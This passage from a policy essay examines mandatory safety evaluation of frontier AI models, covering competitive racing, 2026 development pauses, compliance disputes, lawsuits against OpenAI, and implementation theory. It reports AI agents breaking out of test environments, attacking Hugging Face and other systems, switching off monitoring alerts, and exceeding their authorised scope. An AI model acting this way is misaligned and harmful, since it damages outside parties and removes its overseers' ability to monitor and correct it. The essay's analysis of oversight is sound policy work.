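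These claims come from unnamed people, and a shorter test is not always a worse one. Four days after the report, OpenAI published a new version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which gave another explanation. OpenAI said it could now improve and release models more often, so it needed evaluations that could run at that pace, with deeper checks from time to time. Automated tests may well save months of work, but they don't give outside experts more time to find what the tests miss.

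A developer can also expect to stay ahead only briefly. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 7 September the model shared first place on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines scores from several benchmarks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and by the end of the month that model led the index. If OpenAI had given outside evaluators another 20 business days with Astra, the minimum that the EU's Code recommends, it would have released Astra after Opus 5.5. This is one case on one index, but it shows why a few weeks can matter to a developer.

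Some developers' rules allow for changes in response to what rivals do. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk landscape had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) took this to mean that OpenAI might release even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

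The clause is about safeguards, so it doesn't permit OpenAI to skip an evaluation. But it follows the logic of the assurance game, in which one developer's restraint depends on the others', so a single careless rival could lead a company to lower standards it would have preferred to keep. The framework was still in use in 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* called it the foundation of the company's approach to the most serious risks.

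Anthropic moved in the same direction in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic has probably done more than any other developer to present itself as cautious, so this is strong evidence that a voluntary promise to stop is hard to keep when competition is close.

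### The pauses of 2026

Developers did slow down later that year, sometimes giving up a good deal to do so. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI imposed a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares new models for release, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. It paused more work in September after another agent got round restrictions on internet access. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Meta also delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

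A company in a strict prisoner's dilemma would not have done this while its rivals carried on. One explanation is that the incidents raised the companies' estimates of how much carelessness would hurt them, which moved them towards the 90% column of the table. The shelved release matters most because test results changed a decision about a model customers were expecting.

But the pauses mostly came after something had already gone wrong, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. The pauses are weaker evidence that a developer will wait for the results of a slow test when it has no reason to expect bad news. A mandate would be needed mainly in those cases.

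### Why do developers ask for binding rules?

Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Amodei called for the industry to slow down in September 2026, and that the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI soon voiced support. Developers have also asked Congress for legislation. These requests make sense if the developers are in a race that none of them can leave on its own, because a common rule lets each of them test without falling behind. Critics suspect that the companies want rules that protect their position. The details of the requests give some indication of which view is right.

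OpenAI's federal blueprint of June 2026 would make evaluation by CAISI mandatory before release. This is consistent with OpenAI wanting equal terms, because its rivals would have to comply too. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, shows that the blueprint leaves companies with much influence, since CAISI could not block a release and would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. The blueprint describes its plan to override state laws in more detail than the tests that would replace them. Khan also warns that the cost of audits and evaluations could burden start-ups, depending on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays.

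Anthropic's draft bill is harder to explain as self-protection, because it would let a court suspend models, including Anthropic's. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would also override some state laws, including California's. In June, Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law", so whether it has changed its position depends on how strong the bill is. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI said Anthropic had gone further than other developers with the bill, but he considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

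Both views probably contain some truth. Competition explains why developers want a common rule, and their commercial interests help explain which rule they propose. But wanting equal terms does not explain why the companies being tested should help write the tests. Legislators can accept the request for a common rule and have someone else write them.

### Would a national mandate hand the lead to foreign developers?

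The most common objection to a national mandate is that it binds only some competitors. If American companies have to test and Chinese companies don't, the argument goes, the Americans are like the developer that gets 1 while its rival gets 61. Open-weight models raise a similar problem, because anyone can download and run them and a government cannot recall the copies.

The objection holds under the game's assumption that a developer who tests loses the whole prize. But a real evaluation takes days or weeks, and whether that delay loses the lead depends on how close the rivals are. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, then the leading open-weight model. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Index points don't convert neatly into months, but with a gap that large, a few weeks of testing would be unlikely to decide the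 race. An approval process with no time limit could do much more damage to a developer's lead.

A mandate can also apply to foreign companies. An American law could cover every model offered in the United States, wherever its developer trained it, as the EU's AI Act does in Europe. This would protect American companies from having to compete with untested models at home, but not abroad.

Racing ahead without tests also does harm internationally. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race makes it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research and encourages secrecy about the risks. Fudenberg and Koh think their results about competition between firms may also apply to competition between the two countries. If so, both countries would have reason to hold back when the danger is great enough, if each could see what the other was doing.

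These replies are weakest for open-weight models from abroad. A foreign developer with no sales in a country has little to fear from that country's regulator, and people there can download the model anyway. A national mandate would not reduce the risk from such models.

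## How well have developers complied so far?

Frontier developers usually test their models and publish something about the results, but they are less reliable about publishing on time and covering every risk they promised to cover. No court or regulator appears to have found a developer in breach of an evaluation duty yet, so the evidence about binding rules consists mostly of allegations and official inquiries. The evidence about the earlier voluntary commitments is firmer, because researchers have scored how well developers kept them.

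### Voluntary commitments, 2023 to 2025

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, promised the White House they would test their models before release, with outsiders doing some of the testing. Nine more companies joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 against a rubric based on the eight commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

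The researchers could only score what companies had disclosed, so a company with excellent security but no public description of it would have scored zero. The scores are good evidence of what companies disclosed but weaker evidence of what they did.

At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise, and four more signed later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with published frameworks. IBM, Samsung and Mistral are among the eight signatories not on the list. xAI had only a draft ready for the summit and took about six months to finish it, though it had said it would do so within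 three.

Most leading developers published a safety framework, but they committed to little in it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52%. These scores measure the quality of the commitments, so a developer could score 8% and still do everything its framework requires.

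In 2025, developers also released important models without the usual safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, describing it as experimental, and published its model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April with no system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Anyone can check these dates, so the evidence of late reporting is strong. It doesn't show that the testing was late, because a developer may finish its tests on time and take longer to write them up.

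The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has outside experts grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index*. In the July 2025 edition, only three of the seven companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reported substantive testing for capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C, while xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers received grades in the D range. The grades cover much more than evaluation, and the institute's advocacy may bias them, but the gap between the top three and the rest is wide enough that a different panel would probably find it too.

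### The Midas Project's allegations against OpenAI

SB 53 made frameworks binding in California on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a nonprofit and self-described industry watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High risk for cyberattack. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against behaviour such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI rejected this interpretation but conceded that its wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards applied only when high cyber risk came together with long-range autonomy. It had published this clarification in the safety report released with the model.

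The Midas Project made a broader allegation in September. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it identifies as its SB 53 framework and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code of Practice. The document covers four categories of risk and describes tiers for rating the severity of a model's risks. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that none of the three system cards mentioned the tiers or had a section for any of the four categories.

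OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had evaluated the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and it said that the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations. The Midas Project replied that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down a model. OpenAI's published assessment mattered most for this risk because its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July.

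The two documents overlap more in some categories than in others. The table compares what the framework describes with what OpenAI published about Astra.

| Risk category | Tiers in the Frontier Governance Framework | Published for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Cyber offence** | Three | A Critical rating, defined in almost the same words as Tier 3 |
| **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons** | Three | Test results, and a decision to treat the model as dangerous for biological weapons |
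| **Harmful manipulation** | None; OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" | No section on this risk |
| **Loss of control** | Three, mostly described as exploratory | Tests of behaviour, with no tier and no section on this risk |

For cyberattack, the missing tier matters little in practice because readers can infer it from the Critical rating. For manipulation, OpenAI had no numbered tier to assign, and it says that monitoring after release may address this risk better than testing beforehand. The allegation is strongest on loss of control. A model reaches Tier 2 in that category if, among other things, it can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. Astra's system card contains relevant tests, such as the honeypot experiment, but not OpenAI's conclusion about which tier the model had reached.

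Whether this breaks the law depends partly on what OpenAI promised. The framework commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and to publishing "details of these assessments" when a model launches, but not expressly to publishing the tier itself. OpenAI could therefore argue that it assigned the tiers internally and published enough detail. However, SB 53 separately requires a developer to summarise the assessments made under its framework, and a summary that omits the conclusion on a major risk is hard to defend as adequate.

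If OpenAI never assessed loss of control under the framework, that would be a much more serious failure than an incomplete report. The published documents are not enough to determine which happened, so the violation remains an allegation even though the absence of the tiers is well established.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets plaintiffs enforce other statutes.

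Bonta's main allegation is about how OpenAI ran its tests. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from its experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. He says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already left the test environment. The company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. This resembles a claim under SB 53, but he is referring to safeguards during testing, not the missing risk tiers.

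In its nuisance claim, the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, impose penalties and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has ruled on either claim.

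According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK notes that these are incidents the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) says OpenAI also reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. These reports are strong evidence that OpenAI's controls failed repeatedly, but weaker evidence of deception, which depends on what the company knew when it made its assurances.

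Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state says it still does not know how many incidents there were because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*). OpenAI says it has engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and has published detailed technical and independent reports. A judge can test the obstruction allegation more easily than most of the others by comparing the subpoenas with the replies.

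OpenAI told CBS News that California's lawsuit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* provides some support for this. It reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In all three, a misconfigured test environment had allowed internet access.

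Four nonprofits also sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that several of the companies were investigating incidents in which models acted without human intervention, and that the number of incidents grew from dozens to thousands. Their examples include a false report to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to hack a university's digital library. These are allegations too, and the incidents vary greatly in seriousness. But if even a modest share of them happened as described, weak control over models during testing is a problem across the industry, and OpenAI stands out partly because its worst incident became public.

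The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, and neither case is mainly about a developer that skipped one. A developer can run every test a mandate requires and still endanger the public by testing carelessly.

### What the European Commission has asked

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, less than four weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which requires them to evaluate their models. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, described the office's approach before August as "very cooperative".

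Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. The first covered safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

That second figure is the closest to an official count of noncompliance, but it covers copyright and transparency, not testing. It may also overstate the number of violations. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that models already on the market when the duties began in August 2025 have a transition period, so some of those companies may not have been late. Arab48 also notes that the Commission has not named the recipients and that a request does not establish a violation.

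In October, the Commission's AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies, according to a Euronews report relayed in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission had found the information that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Hardwareluxx's summary of the same report. It wanted to know about their security, their use of outside evaluators and how they monitor their models.

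The companies may be able to argue that the Act does not apply. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on models still in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the office would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act does apply once a model escapes the test environment and affects the EU market. The question could end up in court. By October the Commission had not announced any violation or sanction.

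### Which duties do developers meet?

Developers most reliably meet the duty to publish a safety framework. Publishing one takes little effort, and its absence is obvious. The largest developers now also tend to publish a report when they release a model. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and xAI each released at least one major model without a report. In 2026, all four of the OpenAI releases that the Midas Project criticised came with one. That is an improvement, but the 2026 evidence covers only one company, and the law may not be the only cause.

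The dispute has moved from whether developers publish a report to what the report contains. Both Midas Project allegations concern a mismatch between OpenAI's framework and what it did or published at release. Both times, OpenAI replied that its critics had misunderstood how its documents fit together. OpenAI wrote a new framework in the seven months between the allegations, but the same kind of dispute returned. This suggests that such disputes will continue as long as developers can describe a duty loosely and explain later what they meant.

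Developers have done worst at controlling models during tests and noticing when that control fails. These failures are also the best documented, because the companies have admitted many of them. It is less clear whether these failures violate an evaluation mandate. California's law covers internal use, but it mainly requires developers to describe and follow their own procedures.

The evidence about which companies comply best is uneven because some publish more than others. OpenAI had the highest score on the White House commitments and faces the most public allegations under SB 53, and both partly reflect how much it publishes. A watchdog can check a system card against a detailed framework much more easily than against a vague one. The low grades for xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers are a reason to expect weaker compliance from them, and the small number of SB 53 allegations against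 them is not good evidence that they have complied.

### Why nobody knows the true rate

Since May, OpenAI has made three major releases under its new framework, which it wrote itself. It broke its commitment in all three under the Midas Project's interpretation of the framework, but in none under its own. The estimated compliance rate is therefore either zero or 100%, depending on the interpretation. Only a court ruling, or a settlement that explains what the framework requires, would resolve this.

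Comparing companies is even harder because each sets its own standard. Counting violations would make a developer that ran both of the two tests it promised look better than one that ran nine of the ten it promised.

Outsiders also see only part of what the rules cover. Large developers in California send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's emergency office, not to the public. When a system card doesn't mention a test, readers can't tell whether the developer ran it and left it out or never ran it. Bonta says he still lacks a full list of OpenAI's incidents even though he has subpoena power, so a nonprofit that works from published documents will probably miss much more.

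Developers may not know how well they have complied. OpenAI learned about its worst incident from the victim. Anthropic found its first three cases only because another company's failure prompted it to review its records, and the earliest case had gone unnoticed for months.

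## How does implementation theory judge whether a mandate can work?

Political scientists who study policy implementation ask why laws sometimes change little, even years after they pass. Najam (1995), in *Learning from the Literature on Policy Implementation*, divides their research into three generations. The first assumed that officials would carry out a law almost automatically once it passed. The second used case studies to show that this was wrong, and the third has looked for general explanations. The cases in this research come from fields such as education, land use and pollution control, so applying its theories to AI takes judgment.

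### Many likely steps, one unlikely result

The best-known case study is Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973), about a federal programme to create jobs in Oakland, California. *The EDA in Oakland*, an article about the book, quotes the book's finding that the causes of failure were "of a prosaic and everyday character". Officials needed approvals from many participants and had to maintain each agreement after reaching it.

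Pressman and Wildavsky treated a programme as a chain of agreements, all of which it needs. If the agreements are independent, so that success at one doesn't change the odds at another, the chance that they all succeed is the product of the separate chances. Suppose an evaluation mandate works for a particular model only if eight things happen:

1. The law covers the model.
2. The regulator explains what counts as a sufficient test.
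3. The developer tells the evaluator about the model early enough.
4. The developer and the evaluator agree on access.
5. The evaluator has enough staff and computing power available.
6. The evaluator finishes before the release date.
7. The developer and the evaluator agree on what the results mean.
8. The developer adds safeguards or delays the release if the results call for it.

If each of the eight steps has a 90% chance of success, the chance that all eight succeed is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%, so the mandate would fail more often than it worked. For the mandate to have a 90% chance of working, each step would need a success rate of about 98.7%.

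In 1982, Elinor Bowen replied that people who fail at a step can try again. With one independent retry, both attempts at a step fail 1% of the time, so the chance of completing all eight steps is 0.99^8, or about 92%. Bowen also pointed out that officials can package several approvals, use early agreements to win later ones, or drop parts of a policy. CAISI's standing agreements with developers are a form of packaging, because they settle some questions of access in advance for many models. If such an agreement made steps 3 and 4 certain, the chance of success without retries would rise from 43% to 53%.

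Retries probably help an evaluation mandate less than one would expect from the 0.92 figure. A developer that refuses access to protect its secrets will often refuse again for the same reason. If a retry works only half the time, the overall chance of success is 66%. Retries also take time, which a developer close to its release date may not allow. But developers release new models every few months, so a regulator that misses one can soon try again with the next.

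These numbers illustrate the argument and do not estimate how often a real mandate would succeed. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found that the original calculation depended on its assumptions, that its probabilities had no empirical basis and that it applied to only one special kind of implementation. A regulator with legal powers, such as the European Commission, doesn't need the developer's agreement at every step. CAISI lacks such powers, so its testing is closer to the chain of voluntary agreements that Pressman and Wildavsky described.

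The calculation also leaves out what happens after a failure. Under a release gate, a failed step delays the model's release, so the developer has a strong reason to retry that step.

### Sabatier and Mazmanian's variables

In *Implementation of Public Policy*, Paul Sabatier and Daniel Mazmanian (1980) sort the reasons some laws succeed despite these difficulties into three groups. Tractability is how easy the problem is to solve. Statutory variables describe how well the law organises its implementation. The remaining variables are mostly political and determine how much support the law keeps.

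Any of these can affect a law at five stages: the agency makes decisions, the target group complies or doesn't, the decisions have real effects, people form a view of those effects, and the legislature revises the law. A mandate can succeed at one stage and fail at the next. For example, every developer could comply by testing its models, but if the tests were poor, the risk might not fall. *The Policy Implementation Process* (Van Meter and Van Horn, 1975) likewise notes that a policy can be implemented effectively and still have little impact because it was ill-conceived.

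*Implementation Issues for Programs and Standards*, a teaching summary from CSUN, a California university, lists 16 variables in the full theory. Four concern tractability, seven concern the statute and five concern conditions outside it.

### How tractable is the evaluation of frontier models?

The four tractability variables are the technical difficulty of the problem, the diversity of the regulated behaviour, the size of the target group and the extent of change required. The theory has no numerical scale, so the ratings in the table are judgments. The ratings differ by duty because publishing a safety framework is much easier than passing a test before release.

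| | Publish a framework | Test the model | Allow outside evaluation | Pass a release gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technical difficulty** | Low | High | High | Very high |
| **Diversity of behaviour** | Low | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| **Target group** | Very small | Very small | Very small | Very small |
| **Change required** | Small | Small for the leading developers, larger for others | Moderate | Large |

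**Technical difficulty** counts most heavily against a mandate, because evaluators can't be sure they have elicited a model's full capabilities. The difficulty varies by risk. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Approaches to Implementation Research*, notes that American air pollution regulators were better at cutting emissions from cars than at reducing how far people drove, because they understood and controlled more of the causes of emissions. Similarly, testing for cyberattack is easier than testing for loss of control, because an evaluator can check whether an attack on a browser works, while a model's good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use. A release gate is rated harder than testing alone because someone also has to decide which result is safe enough.

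**Diversity of behaviour** is moderate. Frontier developers do broadly similar work, and many test for the same main risks. But some offer a model only through their own servers, while others let people download it. They also release previews, modified versions and internal tools. A rule written for one kind of release may not fit another, and a regulator cannot simply compare one company's "High" rating with another's.

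**The target group** is the most favourable variable. METR listed only twelve developers with published safety frameworks, so a regulator can know every company by name and follow each major release, which few environmental or traffic regulators can do. The small number also makes each violation more important. A speed limit can work well even if 8% of drivers ignore it. If one of twelve developers skips its evaluation, the noncompliance rate is also about 8%, but the untested model could be the most dangerous of the year, and its release could lead rivals to shorten their own tests. The group may grow as training becomes cheaper.

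**The change required** depends on the duty and the company. The first three duties would require little new from OpenAI, but more from a company with a weaker record, such as xAI. A release gate would be a large change for every developer, since each currently makes the final decision to release its own models.

Sabatier and a colleague found in a study of European higher education that the most successful reforms were ambitious but affected only a limited part of the system, as when Britain created the Open University. Very modest reforms attracted too little commitment, while attempts to change a whole system provoked too much resistance. Requiring outside evaluation of a few of the most capable models would fit the successful pattern better than requiring companies to publish frameworks or requiring approval for every release. Universities are very different from AI companies, though,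 so the study is only a modest argument for outside evaluation.

The small target group makes a mandate more tractable, but the immature tests make it less so. A regulator can fairly easily find out whether each of a dozen companies ran a test, but has much more difficulty judging whether the test was good enough. A mandate is therefore fairly tractable if it requires developers to run and report evaluations, and much less tractable if it requires them to show that a model is safe. More inspectors would do little to help with the second requirement, because they would have no better tests than the companies.

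### What the law and its supporters can control

A well-written statute can partly make up for the difficulty of a problem. The table applies the seven statutory variables, as CSUN lists them, to existing laws.

| Variable | What it means | How the AI laws compare |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear, consistent objectives** | Officials know what the law should achieve | Partly met: the laws name severe risks but do not say how much risk is acceptable |
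| **Adequate causal theory** | The required actions would produce the intended result | Uncertain: testing reduces risk only if the tests find problems and developers act on them |
| **Financial resources** | The agency has enough money | New York charges large developers to fund its new office |
| **Hierarchical integration** | The agencies involved act consistently | Better in the EU, where one office supervises the models; in California, at least four state bodies have a role |
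| **Clear decision rules** | Officials can tell when someone has broken the law | Weak in California if a developer's framework is vague; better under the EU's Code |
| **Commitment of officials** | The people in charge have the motivation and training they need | Promising in the EU, where the AI Office used its new powers within four weeks |
| **Formal access by outsiders** | Watchdogs and affected people can help enforce the law | Limited in California, where the Attorney General enforces SB 53, though the act protects whistleblowers |

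Causal theory deserves the most attention. Every law assumes that its requirements will lead to the intended result in a particular way, and officials need enough authority to make that happen. SB 53 assumes that developers will behave more carefully if they have to publish their commitments and risk a fine for breaking them. That is much less plausible when a company's framework is vague than when it is demanding.

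Letting outsiders take part in enforcement can also make a large difference. According to Sabatier, the people who drafted the American Clean Air Act of 1970 worked hard to give environmental groups the right to take part in lawsuits, and those groups often used it. Under SB 53, a group such as the Midas Project can publish an allegation, but it depends on the Attorney General to seek a penalty.

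The five remaining variables are social, economic and technical conditions; public support; the attitudes and resources of the groups that benefit; support from elected officials; and the leadership skills of the people in charge. The main weakness for the American laws is support from elected officials, because the Trump administration wants to override these laws. The groups that benefit are also hard to organise, because nearly everyone gains from avoiding a catastrophe but few gain enough to spend much time on it, while developers know exactly what a delay would cost them.

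Sabatier and Mazmanian's 1980 account suggests that these factors matter at different times. In the short run, a law's success depends especially on the strength of the statute, the commitment of officials, the resources of the groups affected and a "fixer", an influential person who watches over the law and steps in when something goes wrong. Over a longer period, changes in the economy and society and whether supportive groups remain probably matter most. An evaluation mandate introduced after an incident such as the Hugging Face attack could therefore work well at first and weaken once people stopped paying attention.

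### The six conditions and their record

Sabatier and Mazmanian reduced their long list to a few conditions for success. An article of 1979, Sabatier and Mazmanian's *The Conditions of Effective Implementation*, set out five and suggested ways for legislators to make up for a missing one. Sabatier's 1986 review gives six:

1. The objectives are clear and consistent.
2. The law has an adequate causal theory.
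3. The legal structure encourages officials and the target group to comply.
4. The officials in charge are committed and skilful.
5. Interest groups, legislators and the executive continue to support the law.
6. Changes in social and economic conditions do not seriously undermine that support or the causal theory.

A legislature can deal with the first three when it writes the law. The others depend mostly on what happens afterwards.

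Sabatier reviewed 24 cases in which he, Mazmanian or other scholars had used these ideas. The two most successful, the Open University and the commissions that protected the California coast, also had the best legal design, though the commissions' success was clearest in the short run. The cases also supported Pressman and Wildavsky's point about multiple approvals. The coastal commissions protected scenic views well because they had all the authority they needed. They did worse at giving the public access to beaches, which required at least half a dozen other agencies to cooperate.

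The support of the agency in charge was probably the most consistently important condition. Legislators could not choose a sympathetic agency to run American funding for disadvantaged schoolchildren, for example, and this seriously impeded the programme. For an AI mandate, it matters whether the evaluating agency sees its main job as finding dangerous models or as helping the domestic industry. An agency with both jobs may find it hard to recommend delaying a model's release.

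Sabatier conceded that requiring clear and consistent objectives had been a mistake. Very few of the programmes met that condition, even after ten years, and some had done reasonably well anyway. He proposed judging a programme by whether it reached an acceptable level on each of several goals. Norway's regional colleges rarely excelled at any one of their goals, such as serving local students or meeting national academic standards, but they were satisfactory at all of them. Legislators could judge an evaluation mandate the same way, by asking whether it finds most serious dangers, delays harmless models only briefly and keeps sensitive information secure.

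The theory also fits the compliance record in AI so far. It implies that compliance will be good where a duty is clear and requires little change, and poor where the problem is technically hard. Developers have been most reliable about publishing frameworks, while one of the sharpest disputes concerns OpenAI's assessment of loss of control. This is weak confirmation, because anyone applying the theory now already knows the record. Many of the older cases have the same problem, since scholars explained the outcome after it had happened.

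Another limitation is the time needed to judge a mandate. Sabatier argued that studies covering four to six years miss much of what matters, and he recommended 10 to 20 years. The American programme for disadvantaged schoolchildren looked like a failure at first, but its supporters used the early evaluations to strengthen the law. By that standard it is far too soon to judge SB 53. But if legislators took ten years to learn from their mistakes, developers would have long since replaced the models the rules were written for.

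### Starting from the behaviour

Sabatier and Mazmanian start with a law and follow it down to the people it regulates, which scholars call a top-down approach. Richard Elmore proposed the reverse, which he called backward mapping. In his instructions, quoted in Lane's *The Concept of Implementation*, the analyst begins with "a concrete statement of the behavior" that creates the need for a policy, then describes what organisations could do to affect that behaviour and what effect to expect. The analyst works out what each level of government should contribute only after these steps.

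Suppose a manager at an AI developer has announced a launch in three weeks and learns that an outside evaluation will take five. Backward mapping starts with the manager's decision whether to wait. The manager might wait if the evaluator had received an early version of the model a month earlier, if another executive had to approve the launch, or if the company faced a serious penalty for going ahead. Each possibility requires something different from the government. Early access may need a rule about when testing begins, while a penalty needs a regulator that will notice the violation.

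The method gives a different answer for the Hugging Face attack, which happened during a test. Legislators could easily overlook such attacks if they began with a pre-deployment mandate and looked for ways to enforce it. Starting with what OpenAI's staff did would lead them to look first at security during testing.

A related group of "bottom-up" researchers, led by Benny Hjern, maps everyone involved in a problem before deciding how important a government programme is. Sabatier describes a Dutch study of this kind, which found that energy policy and fuel prices affected companies' pollution control more than the pollution programmes did. Similarly, a rival's release date may have more effect than any current AI law on how long a developer tests a model. A study of the law alone would probably overestimate its influence.

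Sabatier's main objection is that bottom-up researchers tend to take people's preferences and resources as given, even though an earlier law may have shaped them. If researchers interviewed a developer's safety staff in a few years, they might find a team with the power to delay a launch, without noticing that the team gained this power because the company needed someone to answer to regulators.

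He recommends the top-down approach where one public programme dominates and the bottom-up approach where many organisations are involved. On that basis, a top-down analysis suits the AI Act fairly well. No single programme dominates in the United States, so a bottom-up analysis that starts with the developers would work better there.

### Are AI mandates only symbolic?

In the 1990s, Richard Matland tried to reconcile the two approaches with a matrix based on ambiguity and conflict. A policy is ambiguous if its goals or the means of reaching them are unclear. Conflict is high if the people involved want incompatible things and care about the result. Each combination produces a different kind of implementation, and the AI examples in the table show that a single mandate can contain several kinds.

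| | Low conflict | High conflict |
|---|---|---|
| **Low ambiguity** | **Administrative:** success depends mainly on resources. *Example: publishing a safety framework* | **Political:** success depends mainly on power. *Example: a release gate based on a defined test* |
| **High ambiguity** | **Experimental:** results depend on local conditions and who takes part. *Example: early research on testing for manipulation* | **Symbolic:** results depend on which coalition is strongest where people carry out the policy. *Example: a duty to assess loss of control* |

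AI mandates arguably belong in Matland's symbolic cell, because their most important terms are unclear and a great deal of money depends on how those terms are interpreted. The AI Act, for example, requires "state-of-the-art" evaluation while the state of the art is still changing. In the symbolic cell, the people closest to the work largely decide what a policy means in practice, and in AI evaluation most of those people work for the developers. The dispute over OpenAI's risk tiers follows this pattern.

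But the symbolic label doesn't fit every duty. The duty to publish a framework is clear, and few developers object to it. Developers' requests for federal legislation also suggest that they accept the general aim of testing, though they disagree with their critics about who should control it. The label fits best where a rule concerns loss of control or the adequacy of a test.

A duty can also move from one cell to another. If a court decided exactly what a developer had to publish about loss of control, the ambiguity would fall but the conflict would remain. The outcome would then depend more on whether the state was powerful enough to enforce the ruling. A legislature that tries to settle every detail at the start might write a poor test into law. Weaver (2012), in *But Will It Work?*, notes that vague wording may leave room to respond to new experience and may be necessary to get a proposal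 adopted. However, officials can lose a lot of time arguing about what the wording means.

### Why a developer might not comply

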